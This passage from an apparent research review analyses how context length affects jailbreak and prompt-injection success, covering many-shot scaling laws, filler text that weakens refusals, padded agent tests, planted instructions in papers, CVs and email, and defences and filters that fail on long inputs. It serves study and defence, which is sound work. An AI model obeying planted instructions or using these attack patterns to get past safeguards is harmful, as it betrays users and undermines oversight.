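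The average errors were 0.1599 for the logistic law, 0.1628 for the Bayesian law, 0.1637 for the bounded power law and 0.1675 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. These errors were measured on the same data the laws were fitted to, so the evidence that the Bayesian law extrapolates better comes entirely from the artificial data.

The averages combine tasks with very different errors. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law's error ranged from about 0.01 to 0.11. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, whose typical error was larger than the average probability. Low probabilities inflate a normalised error, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, none of the laws described the jailbreak data well for most of the models. The jailbreak data also measured success only indirectly, as the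 probability that an answer to a harmful request begins with "Here is how".

The context windows in these tests held only 4,000 to 8,192 tokens, and Arora and colleagues dropped the last 10% of each because many models degrade there. This is reasonable for studying learning from examples, but it leaves a serious gap for forecasting, because an attacker with a long prompt may well use the whole window. In a million-token window, the last 10% would hold about 300 examples of the size that Anil and colleagues used.

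A forecast for that region could be wrong in either direction. A degraded model might fail to follow the pattern in the examples, which would weaken the attack, or its refusals might fail first, which would strengthen it. All four laws continue smoothly to the end of the window and beyond, so none can represent either outcome. It is also unclear whether the degradation would start at 90% of a much larger window or at a fixed number of tokens.

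### What a lower prior buys

The choice of law matters a great deal for judging a defence. Suppose safety training lowers the prior odds of the harmful task but leaves the likelihood ratio at 1.2 per example. The two tasks become equally likely after n* examples, where

n* = ln(ρ₋/ρ₊) / ln R.

With prior odds of 10⁻³, n* is 6.91/0.182, or about 38. Cutting the odds to 10⁻⁶ raises n* to about 76. Each further thousandfold cut adds about 38 shots, however low the odds (and so however safe the model) already were.

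A power law gives a different result. If a power law with no floor gives a one-word harmful answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 at one shot and 50% at 38 shots, its exponent is 0.63. If training then lowers the one-shot probability to one in a million, the intercept, which is the negative log-likelihood at one shot, doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. This multiplies the number of shots needed to reach 50% by 2^(1/0.63), or about 3.

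| Starting odds or probability | Bayesian law, shots to reach even odds | Power law, shots to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 38 | 38 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 113 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 114 | 215 |
| 10⁻¹² | 152 | 339 |

The gap would be wider with a smaller exponent, such as the 0.2 in the earlier example, where the factor was 32.

These two invented curves would be easy to tell apart with clean data. At ten shots, before any extra training, the Bayesian law gives a probability of 0.6% and the power law gives 20%. Real data are noisier, and the fitted laws have additional parameters for floors and ceilings. On the seven real models, the two laws fitted about equally well. A developer could therefore fit both to the same measurements and get very different estimates of how much protection another round of training would provide.

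The Bayesian version of this argument has some independent theoretical support. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. They prove that, if the two are distinct enough, some prompt will bring out the ill-behaved one however small its initial weight ρ. The length that suffices, in sentences, is

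(ln(1/ρ) + ln(4/ε)) / β,

where β is the minimum average evidence per sentence and ε is how close the model must come to behaving like the bad component. A thousandfold cut in ρ adds 6.9/β sentences to this length. Their estimates of β for Llama models ranged from 5 to 20, so the addition is only 0.3 to 1.4 sentences. These estimates are rough, because nobody can extract the components from a real model and Wolf and colleagues used specially fine-tuned models in their place.

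### Does each example carry the same evidence?

A thousandfold cut in the prior odds adds a fixed 38 shots only if every example multiplies the odds by the same amount. Anil and colleagues' results for deception suggest that the multiplier shrinks as shots are added. The odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.08 per shot between 16 and 32 shots, but by only about 1.01 between 64 and 128. At 1.01, the same cut in the prior odds would add nearly 700 shots. This evidence is only suggestive because the success rates are averages over many requests. If some requests are much easier than others, the average can flatten even when each request follows the simple law.

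Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built diminishing returns into the Bayesian law. In their version, the log-odds after N examples are

b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly its value declines. The tasks become equally likely at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). Cutting the prior odds from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles −b. If α is 0, this doubles N*, as before. If α is 0.5, it quadruples N*, so an attack that needed 38 shots would need 152. A lower prior now multiplies the number of shots, much as a higher intercept does in the power law. So the disagreement is really about whether later examples carry less evidence than earlier ones, and a Bayesian can take either side.

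Bigelow and colleagues tested the effect of the prior fairly directly. They added a vector to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a method called activation steering, which in their theory raises or lowers b. The number of examples needed to switch the model's behaviour changed roughly as the formula predicts, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values. This is good evidence that the prior and the examples combine as the law describes. However, they tested the predictions on steering strengths left out of the fit, not on longer prompts. The main tests used personality questions and at most 128 examples.

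The same limitation applies to a 2026 test of a related law. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* fitted a logistic curve to success rates, with the number of harmful examples as one of four inputs. The curve predicted rates for unseen combinations of inputs with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. But the prompts had at most 12 examples, and the paper does not report a separate error for the longest prompts.

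A good fit also doesn't prove that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, since laws with no Bayesian basis fit their data equally well. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a curve much like Bigelow and colleagues' to examine whether a model is inferring a hidden structure or just copying patterns from recent tokens.

It is also uncertain whether safety training changes only the prior. Arora and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with its base model. They concluded that this training lowered the prior on harmful behaviour but left the model's knowledge of it intact, so enough examples could still bring it out. But their other fitted parameters changed too. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, P₊ fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in the tuned one, while K rose from 0.015 to 0.035. Taken literally, this P₊ means the tuned model would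 never begin more than 39% of its answers with the chosen phrase, however many examples it saw. The change is therefore not only in the prior, though it may reflect a change in wording more than in willingness to help.

Training could even make later examples more effective. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in a safety-trained Llama 2 model than in a version without safety training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so each bad sentence in the prompt is stronger evidence. If the evidence per example in the earlier calculation became five times as strong while the prior odds fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, the attack would need about 15 shots instead of 38. By contrast, the flatter slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery achieved by fine-tuning would correspond to weaker evidence per example, so an attack would need more shots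 at any prior.

### A law for ordinary tasks, past the context limit

The Bayesian law has no term for the size of the context window. The context-aware scaling law of Montgomery and colleagues does, though it describes performance on ordinary tasks instead of attacks. It multiplies three terms:

performance = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × S.

Here C is training compute, n is the prompt length in tokens, and the other letters in the brackets are fitted constants. The brackets rise towards 1 as compute and prompt length increase. S is close to 1 when the prompt fits in the context window and close to 0 when it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, a long prompt is of little use to a model trained with little compute.

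On arithmetic problems, the switch cut the average error from 0.104 to 0.014 for prompts longer than the model's window, and from 0.019 to 0.010 for prompts within it. These figures come from fits to all the data, but the held-out test described earlier also included prompts that exceeded a model's window.

Failure beyond the limit is fairly easy to predict, however, because the models produce almost nothing useful there and the formula already includes this collapse. Performance just below the limit is harder to predict. Montgomery and colleagues also ran their models on RULER, a synthetic test of finding and using information in long texts. The 7-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token window scored 0.776 at 4,000 tokens, 0.383 at 64,000 and 0.129 at 128,000, so its performance had mostly disappeared before the prompt exceeded the window.

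The formula cannot reproduce such a decline because its length term only rises and its switch flips within about ten tokens of the limit. The formula worked for the three tasks in the study because the added text consisted of helpful examples. It also cannot represent another of their findings, that extending a model's window slightly lowered its scores on common-sense questions and translation at the same prompt length.

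B and n₀ affect the prediction only through the combination B/n₀^β, so many pairs of values give exactly the same curve. *Context Scaling* (2026), a review of the field, describes n₀ as a characteristic context length for each task, but the fit can't determine n₀ on its own. For arithmetic, the fitted n₀ of about 130,000 tokens was the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, so it is not evidence of the length at which arithmetic stops improving.

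## Long contexts filled with harmless or meaningless text

Several experiments have found that filler text, such as essays or random words, can change how often a model refuses, sometimes by a great deal. Refusals can become more or less frequent, and some of the measured curves rise, fall and rise again. The laws described so far don't predict these effects, because they treat a long prompt as a series of examples, each of which makes another harmful answer more likely, and filler contains no such examples.

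### Length and the number of examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues concluded in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the context matters more than its content. They used 50 harmful questions, chosen because models refused them without filler. Each prompt consisted of an instruction, then up to 128,000 tokens of filler, then one of the questions. The filler was harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless ones, a mixture of the two, a single pair repeated many times, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text. They ran each test five times with the examples shuffled, mainly on six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had accepted or refused.

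To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, Kim and colleagues made three sets of harmful examples, with about 1,000, 250 and 64 tokens per example. Filling 128,000 tokens takes 128 of the longest examples or 2,048 of the shortest. The rates below are for Llama 3.1 70B. They would be equal within each row if only length mattered, and equal for prompts with the same number of examples (in brackets) if only that number mattered.

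| Tokens of examples | 1,000 tokens each | 250 tokens each | 64 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61% (2) | 4% (8) | 62% (32) |
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

The number of examples does not determine the outcome, since 128 examples gave rates of 88%, 4% and 68%. Length doesn't determine it either, except in the bottom row, since rates at 8,000 tokens ranged from 2% to 68%. The conclusion that length is the main factor therefore holds for this model only near the end of its context window. Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly at 128,000 tokens, with rates of 92%, 87% and 64%, while the other four models never exceeded 14% at that length.

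### A rise, a fall and a rebound

Kim and colleagues described three phases in their curves: a weak point at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, a decline, and a rebound near the maximum length. The next table shows these phases for Llama 3.1 70B with the 250-token harmful examples. Each column has a different opening instruction: an ordinary one, one that tells the model to ignore its restrictions, and a stronger published jailbreak.

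| Examples (tokens) | Ordinary | Override | Stronger jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 87% |
| 2 (500) | 0% | 49% | 91% |
| 8 (2,000) | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| 32 (8,000) | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 128 (32,000) | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 256 (64,000) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 512 (128,000) | 78% | 88% | 78% |

(The 88% here and the 85% in the previous table are two published figures for the same condition.)

The weak point and the decline probably come from the opening instruction, since neither appears with the ordinary instruction. With 128 or 256 examples, the choice of instruction changed the success rate by at most six percentage points on any of the six models. The instruction is at the start of the prompt and the question is at the end, so each added example moves the instruction further from the answer. By 32,000 tokens, the instruction seems to have lost nearly all its influence. The rebound appears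 under all three instructions, so it must have another cause.

The rebound is too large to be noise, because the Wilson intervals for 50 questions don't overlap: 1% to 13% around a rate of 4%, and 76% to 94% around 88%. But the rebound was large in only two of the six models. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 10% with two examples under the override instruction and stayed at zero from four examples onwards. The rebound is also a single measurement, taken when the window was about 98% full, a region that Arora and colleagues left out of their fits. GPT-4o was instructed to judge mainly whether the model had accepted the request, so it may have counted rambling or broken answers as successes.

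The small error bars understate the uncertainty about the early weak point. With one harmful example and the override instruction, the rate on Llama 3.1 70B was 47%, with a standard deviation of under 3 points between runs. When Kim and colleagues used a different example in each run, the average was 32% and the standard deviation was 31 points. So the shuffling probably didn't change which examples appeared in the shortest prompts, and the height of the weak point may depend on those examples.

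A monotone curve, which only rises or only falls, cannot fit a success rate that goes from 3% to 49%, then down to 0% and up to 88%. This rules out the power law, the logistic curve and the two-task Bayesian law, whatever their floors and ceilings. A monotone curve could pass close to the points for the ordinary instruction, but it would have to jump from 4% to 78% when the length doubles. Tests only up to 64,000 tokens would have given no reason to forecast that jump.

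The NLL did not predict this irregularity. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell steadily as the number of harmful examples grew, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. This supports the earlier argument that a smooth NLL curve is a poor basis for forecasting success.

### Harmless filler

Harmless and meaningless filler also produced curves with peaks and troughs. These are results for Llama 3.1 70B, all with the override instruction:

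| Filler | Highest rate up to 64,000 tokens | Lowest rate between that peak and 64,000 | Rate at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 49% at 500 | 0% at 4,000 | 85% |
| Harmless examples | 90% at 500 | 0% at 64,000 | 33% |
| Mixed examples | 93% at 500 | 2% from 8,000 | 68% |
| Meaningless examples | 61% at 2,000 | 0% from 32,000 | 76% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 68% at 8,000 | 21% at 64,000 | 85% |
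| Essays | 91% at 8,000 | 17% at 64,000 | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 56% at 8,000 | 28% at 32,000 | 95% |

With the essays, attack success rose from 3% at 512 tokens to 91% at 8,000. A rising curve fitted to those lengths would predict nearly 100% at 128,000 tokens, but the measured rate was 15%. This forecast error is in the opposite direction from the one for the harmful examples.

A single harmless example, about 250 tokens long, raised the attack success rate from 3% to 83%. The increase may have more to do with the question-and-answer format, since so little text can't cause a failure to cope with long inputs.

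Kim and colleagues tested the ordinary instruction only with harmful examples, so all their tests of harmless filler used the override instruction. Their experiments therefore show that harmless filler can make an existing jailbreak much stronger, but not that it is enough to jailbreak a model by itself.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found nearly the opposite effect. They presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation and measured compliance on 1,404 harmful questions. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply, even though the prompts became longer. It had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decrease to harmless examples reinforcing the model's usual role as a helpful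 and harmless assistant.

### Related text and the position of the request

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless text without an override instruction. The researchers combined each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, harmless passages on a related subject, written by a language model. The success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It fell from 58% to 54.5% on Mistral 7B. The rise for Llama is much larger than chance would explain, but the rise for Gemini amounts to about five requests out of 80 and could be noise.

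They concluded that context length itself is a main cause of the weaker refusals, but one of their own comparisons suggests that the filler's content also matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated web-page code had much less effect than related text of the same length. Related text may weaken refusals more because it makes the request look like part of an ordinary reading task.

In prompts of 20,000 tokens, a harmful request also succeeded more often when it came before the filler than after it. On Llama 3.1 8B, success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen2.5 7B refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there, probably because it tended to overlook the request. A browser agent built on GPT-4o was also more vulnerable when the harmful goal came first. Shah and colleagues suggest that software for long documents should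 put the user's request at the end.

### A longer prompt or more attempts

Shah and colleagues also calculated whether an attacker with a limited number of tokens should spend them on longer prompts or on more attempts. If a request takes 100 tokens and the filler L tokens, a budget of B tokens pays for

N = B/(100 + L)

attempts. They estimated each request's success probability p from 100 runs, calculated the chance of at least one success as 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averaged this over the requests. The best filler length was 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000 and 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000. In other words, about nine longer attempts beat 100 short ones, and about five much longer attempts beat 500.

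This is surprising, because adding 1,000 tokens of filler means each attempt uses eleven times as many tokens, and even the longest filler multiplied the average success rate on Llama by only 2.5. If each short attempt had a 23.7% chance of success on every request, 100 attempts per request would almost certainly succeed on all of them. The advantage of longer prompts must therefore come from requests on which short prompts almost never succeed.

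For those requests, 100 runs are too few. A request with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 runs. The formula would then predict no success for any number of attempts, even though 500 real attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. This error favours long prompts, especially at large budgets. The formula also favours short prompts by leaving out the tokens in the model's answers, which make up a larger share of a short attempt. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the claim that longer prompts are always the better use of a budget needs to be tested with real attempts.

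### Agents with padded contexts

An agent has to carry out a task as well as decide whether to refuse it, and long contexts can affect both. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful or benign tasks. They chose the easiest version, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens placed after the task description, the results were:

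| Model | Context window | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million | rose from about 5% to 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

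The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate as about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text gives it as half the original 80%. By either figure, the padding lowered Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate, while the same padding raised GPT-4.1 nano's. In a further test at 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 nano refused less often than at 200,000, so its refusal rate did not rise steadily with context length.

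The models' performance fell sharply at a small fraction of their advertised context windows. In the worst cases, scores on both benign and harmful tasks had fallen by more than half by about 100,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's scores dropped suddenly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1 nano's declined more gradually. Both models' scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task description. On GPT-4.1 nano, coherent prose lowered scores less than random tokens did, and descriptions of other tasks lowered them the most.

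These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may stay capable in longer contexts. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed them through commercial services, which may have added safety filters. The specific context lengths and rates are therefore unlikely to carry over to other models.

### Refusal and ability need separate curves

A model that can no longer do a task will not do a harmful one either, so it can appear safer as it becomes less capable. The rate of completed harm is

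(1 − refusal rate) × (completion rate among tasks it does not refuse).

Suppose that in a short context an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of those it accepts, or 18% of all harmful tasks. In a long context, it refuses only 40% but completes only 10% of those it accepts, or 6% of the total. By completion rate, the agent is three times safer in the long context, although it accepts three times as many harmful tasks. A successor that also refused 40% in a long context, but was as capable there as in a short one, would complete 54% of all harmful tasks.

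As the context grew, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its scores on harmful tasks collapsed. Mistral 7B showed a milder version of this pattern in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, where its refusals became rarer but its rate of harmful answers fell slightly. They detected refusals with fixed phrases and harmful answers with a trained classifier. Kim and colleagues reported rates that are closer to acceptance rates, so they are weak evidence of whether the answers would have been useful.

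Models can perform worse on longer inputs even when they can find the relevant text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding dropped by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, although the five models could retrieve all the information they needed. Safety tests therefore need benign tasks of the same length and difficulty as a control.

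Refusal rates can also be misleading. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in long contexts. Grok 4 Fast refused some benign tasks too. Other refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, so they did not always prevent the first steps of a harmful task. A complete test would plot refusals, success on benign tasks and completed harmful tasks against context length.

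### The same length, but more reasoning

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) held the length fixed and varied how much a model had to infer. They tested 100 harmful requests without any text from novels, and with it at total lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. In one condition, the request appeared in plain words. In three others, the model had to infer it by combining separate pieces of information. The final question was neutral and identical in every condition.

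The table gives average safety rates for 15 models, counting an answer as "safe" unless the judge gave it the maximum score for harmful compliance.

| Added text | Request stated | Request inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Having to infer the request affected the safety rate far more than length did. It lowered the rate by about 44 points with no added text and by about 53 points at both longer lengths. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered the rate by 13 points for inferred requests and 5 for stated ones, and nearly all of the drop came in the first 16,000 tokens. For stated requests, most models barely changed, and much of the average decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%.

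A benign control makes loss of ability an unlikely explanation for these results. Fu and colleagues built harmless requests in the same way and tested whether three of the models could infer them. GPT-oss-20b succeeded on 95% to 100% at every length, but at 64,000 tokens it was safe on only 40% of the harmful requests that required the most inference. Some other models became safer as length increased. Qwen3-Next 80B, for example, went from 29% to 64% safe on the same kind of request. Without a benign control for this model, it is unclear whether it became better at recognizing harm or worse at understanding the text.

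Extra reasoning reduced the effect of length, much as it had weakened many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1 models. With low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 72% of inferred requests without added text and to 12% at 64,000 tokens. With high effort, the figures were 92% and 63%.

In the comparison between stated and inferred requests, the separate pieces could include technical details of the answer, while the stated request contained none. A model could therefore produce a harmful answer partly by repeating what it had just read. Some of the 44-point gap may exist because models are more willing to summarise harmful material than to write it from scratch, not because they fail to recognise an inferred goal.

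### Possible explanations

One common explanation is that filler dilutes attention. A model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens in its context, so more filler can leave less for the harmful request. The clearest evidence comes from the separate classifiers that filter unsafe text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) lengthened inputs by either surrounding an unsafe passage with neutral Wikipedia text or repeating the passage to reach the same length. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe inputs that the filters caught fell by 51 percentage points with neutral text but only 18 with repetition. In the six filters they examined internally, adding neutral text reduced attention to the unsafe passage to between a fifth and a third of its original level. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes a similar mechanism in reasoning models, in which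 harmless text weakens the internal signal for refusal.

GPT-4.1 nano refused more often in long contexts, and most of the 15 models that Fu and colleagues tested still caught a request of a few words in 64,000 tokens of fiction. Dilution alone doesn't explain either result, because it would make refusals fall steadily as filler is added.

Distance may explain more, because filler can weaken the effect of any text it separates from the answer, including instructions. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put book passages between a safety instruction at the start of the prompt and a jailbreak at the end. The instruction protected the model (mainly Qwen3.5 4B) less as the gap grew, and eventually the model did worse than with the same padding and no instruction. Defences that acted on the model's internal processing at every token kept working. In the experiments by Kim and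 colleagues, the distant text was the attacker's override instruction, so filler beyond the first few thousand tokens mostly helped the defender. In those by Shah and colleagues, the distant text was the harmful request, and more filler usually helped the attacker. A trend measured with one arrangement of the prompt could therefore reverse with another.

Another possible explanation is that long inputs are rare in safety training. Shah and colleagues point out that harmful requests in training data usually come immediately before a refusal, without thousands of tokens in between. *LongSafety* (2024) found that safety training on long contexts made models safer on long inputs, with some benefit at lengths outside the training data. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since such training could help whatever the cause. Gaps in training would also explain why different models change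 in different directions, but we can't use them to predict the direction or size of the change.

None of these explanations accounts for the jump from 4% to 88% on Llama 3.1 70B between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Testing several lengths in between, with benign questions as a control and a judge that checks whether the answers are usable, would show whether the model stopped refusing or became unable to answer.

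## Planted instructions in long documents and the filters that look for them

In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user hides an instruction in a document, email, web page or code file that the model will read while working for the user. In the experiments on filler, by contrast, the harmful request came from the user. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. Some researchers, for example, have used white or very small type to hide instructions in their manuscripts for any AI reviewer to give a high rating.

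The planted instruction may be outside what safety training covers. Giving a paper a high rating, for example, is harmless in itself, so the model has to recognize where the instruction came from. An attack here counts as successful if the model follows the planted instruction.

Longer documents make little consistent difference to undefended models, which often obey planted instructions at any length, but they can greatly affect the defences. Most of the studies compared two to four lengths, one compared eight, and none fitted a curve to success rates against length.

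### Reviews, CVs, code and email

Most earlier benchmarks for prompt injection used inputs of a few hundred tokens at most. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Its four test suites cover reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. Each suite has 100 documents written by GPT-5, plus a set of real ones. Depending on the suite, the attacker wants the paper rated 8 or 9 out of 9, the candidate shortlisted, the code change approved, or a particular link included in the summary.

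Some of these outcomes happen without any attack, since a model may approve a code change on its merits. Liu and colleagues therefore measured a no-attack baseline for each of their eight models. The table gives results for two of them. The plain attack just states the instruction, and the strongest of the six handwritten attacks is worded as if it came from someone in authority.

| Task | GPT-4.1: none / plain / strongest | Llama 3.1 8B: none / plain / strongest |
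|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 1% / 59% / 79% | 3% / 100% / 100% |
| CV screening | 5% / 18% / 98% | 7% / 100% / 100% |
| Email summary | 0% / 0% / 68% | 0% / 21% / 70% |
| Code review | 27% / 30% / 86% | 13% / 34% / 87% |

Without the baseline, the plain attack on GPT-4.1 would seem to work on 30% of code reviews, though it probably had no effect. Newer models are also vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, the strongest handwritten attack succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5 9B, against baselines of 8% and 10%.

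The attack success rate depends heavily on the task. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 followed planted instructions 68% of the time when completing code, but at most 13% of the time in each of five other long-document tasks. If success rates differ between two benchmarks with different document lengths, the tasks alone could therefore explain the difference.

The success rate also depends on where the instruction is placed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate in code review was 53% with the instruction in the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% in the last line. In email summaries, the rates for the same positions were 62%, 71% and 70%. This fits the earlier evidence that text has less influence the farther it is from the answer.

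### The same attack with more of the paper

The most useful experiment on length in *LongPIBench* is in an appendix. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model the same and varied how much of the paper the model received. Of the six defences they tested, four, including warnings and markers around the document, left the attack success rate at 90% or more at every length, so longer inputs could hardly make them worse. The other two, PromptLocate and Meta SecAlign 8B, worked well on short inputs. PromptLocate looks for the planted text and removes it, and Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in documents.

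| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The bottom row needs correcting because its figure for every defence equals the average over all four test suites, not the result for paper review. The main results for paper review alone are 100% with no defence, 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with Meta SecAlign. If these figures are right, the failure rates of both defences rose more steeply than the table shows.

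The main results also list undefended success rates of 97% for email and 94% for code review, supposedly on Llama 3.1 8B, but the rates reported elsewhere for the same model and attack are 70% and 87%. The higher figures match those for Qwen3 8B. The exact size of each defence's effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is hardly in doubt.

Meta SecAlign's failure on the full paper would have been very hard to forecast from the shorter versions. Attack success rates on those two versions were 0% and 2%, a difference too small to distinguish with 100 papers, and any reasonable curve through them would have predicted a low rate for the full paper. Three lengths are also too few to test a curve with three parameters (height, slope and floor), because such a curve can usually pass through any three points that level off.

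### The same questions at two lengths

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a larger paired comparison called LC-Inj-SQuAD. They started from 900 short passages, each with a question and a planted instruction. For each passage, they found the sentence that answers the question and had GPT-5.4 mini expand the text before and after it without revealing the answer. The 694 samples that passed their checks grew from a few hundred words at most to an average of 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens. The question and the answer sentence stayed the same, so length is nearly the only difference between the versions, although a model wrote most of the longer text.

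They tested five kinds of attack on three models. The table gives the average success rate in per cent, first on short documents and then on long ones.

| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 → 87 | 70 → 76 | 76 → 73 |
| Reminder: tells the model to ignore instructions in the text | 90 → 85 | 43 → 81 | 71 → 71 |
| Instructional: warns of malicious content | 86 → 87 | 51 → 80 | 65 → 59 |
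| Spotlight: marks where the document begins and ends | 74 → 62 | 57 → 58 | 61 → 52 |
| Sandwich: repeats the user's question after the text | 62 → 52 | 29 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| RAGDefender: drops passages that look out of place | 83 → 87 | 52 → 81 | 69 → 66 |
| MELON: reruns the model without the user's task and compares | 46 → 21 | 14 → 11 | 16 → 12 |
| INDIRECT-PIA: a trained detector that removes instructions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
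| MINE: keeps only the sentences most relevant to the question | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 |

With no defence, lengthening the documents changed the average by at most about five points. The average rose sharply only with Reminder, Instructional and RAGDefender, and only on Llama 3.1 70B. Phan and colleagues conclude that longer text dilutes the warnings. But on the other two models, Reminder had little effect even in short documents, so it had little room to get worse. Distance from the answer could also explain the result, since Reminder goes before the document. Sandwich puts its text after the document, next to the answer, and its average did not get worse on any model.

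The averages combine attacks whose success rates changed in opposite directions. With Sandwich on Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of the plainest attack fell from 16% to 4% on long documents, while the rate for an attack that imitates the end of one conversational turn and the start of another rose from 16% to 33%.

As with the padded agents, a low attack success rate can also mean that the model did nothing useful. With MELON, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 30% of the questions correctly on short documents and 23% on long ones. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but when the planted text imitated a natural change of subject, the same model answered only 4% of questions correctly on short documents and 20% on long ones. With MINE, its average accuracy was 92% on short documents and 89% on long ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports the same problem on real web pages, where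 small models given long raw input often failed to produce a usable answer.

MINE's near-zero rates held only against attackers who did not know about it. Phan and colleagues designed an attack to get past it, which succeeded on Llama 3.1 70B 5% of the time on short documents and 23% on long ones. Part of the reason may be that MINE kept 5 passages from each short document but 40 from each long one, which gave the planted text more chances to get through. So a defence can look unaffected by length under standard attacks and still be weaker in long documents.

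Agents without a defence show no consistent effect of length either. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted complete instructions in material that agents retrieved from email, code repositories and chat. The average success rate over four models was 29% without filler and 25% with 8,000 tokens of filler. The success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.1 and rose from 10% to 19% on Qwen3.6 27B. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each condition, so these rates reflect an attacker who adapts to the length.

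They also tested a stronger attack of their own on seven models. Its average success rate was 54% with 2,000 tokens of filler, 56% with 4,000, and 61% with both 8,000 and 16,000. Although the average seems to level off, the rate on GPT-5.1 rose to 65% at 8,000 tokens and then dropped to 49% at 16,000.

### Filters and dilution

A developer can put a separate filter in front of the model to look for planted text, instead of relying on the model to ignore it. Many of these filters fail badly on long documents. Of the nine that Liu and colleagues tested, two flagged every document, harmless or not, and two flagged none. Geng and colleagues found the same two extremes with three filters. PIShield, a better filter in Liu and colleagues' test, raised no false alarms but missed between 13% and 85% of attacks, depending on the task.

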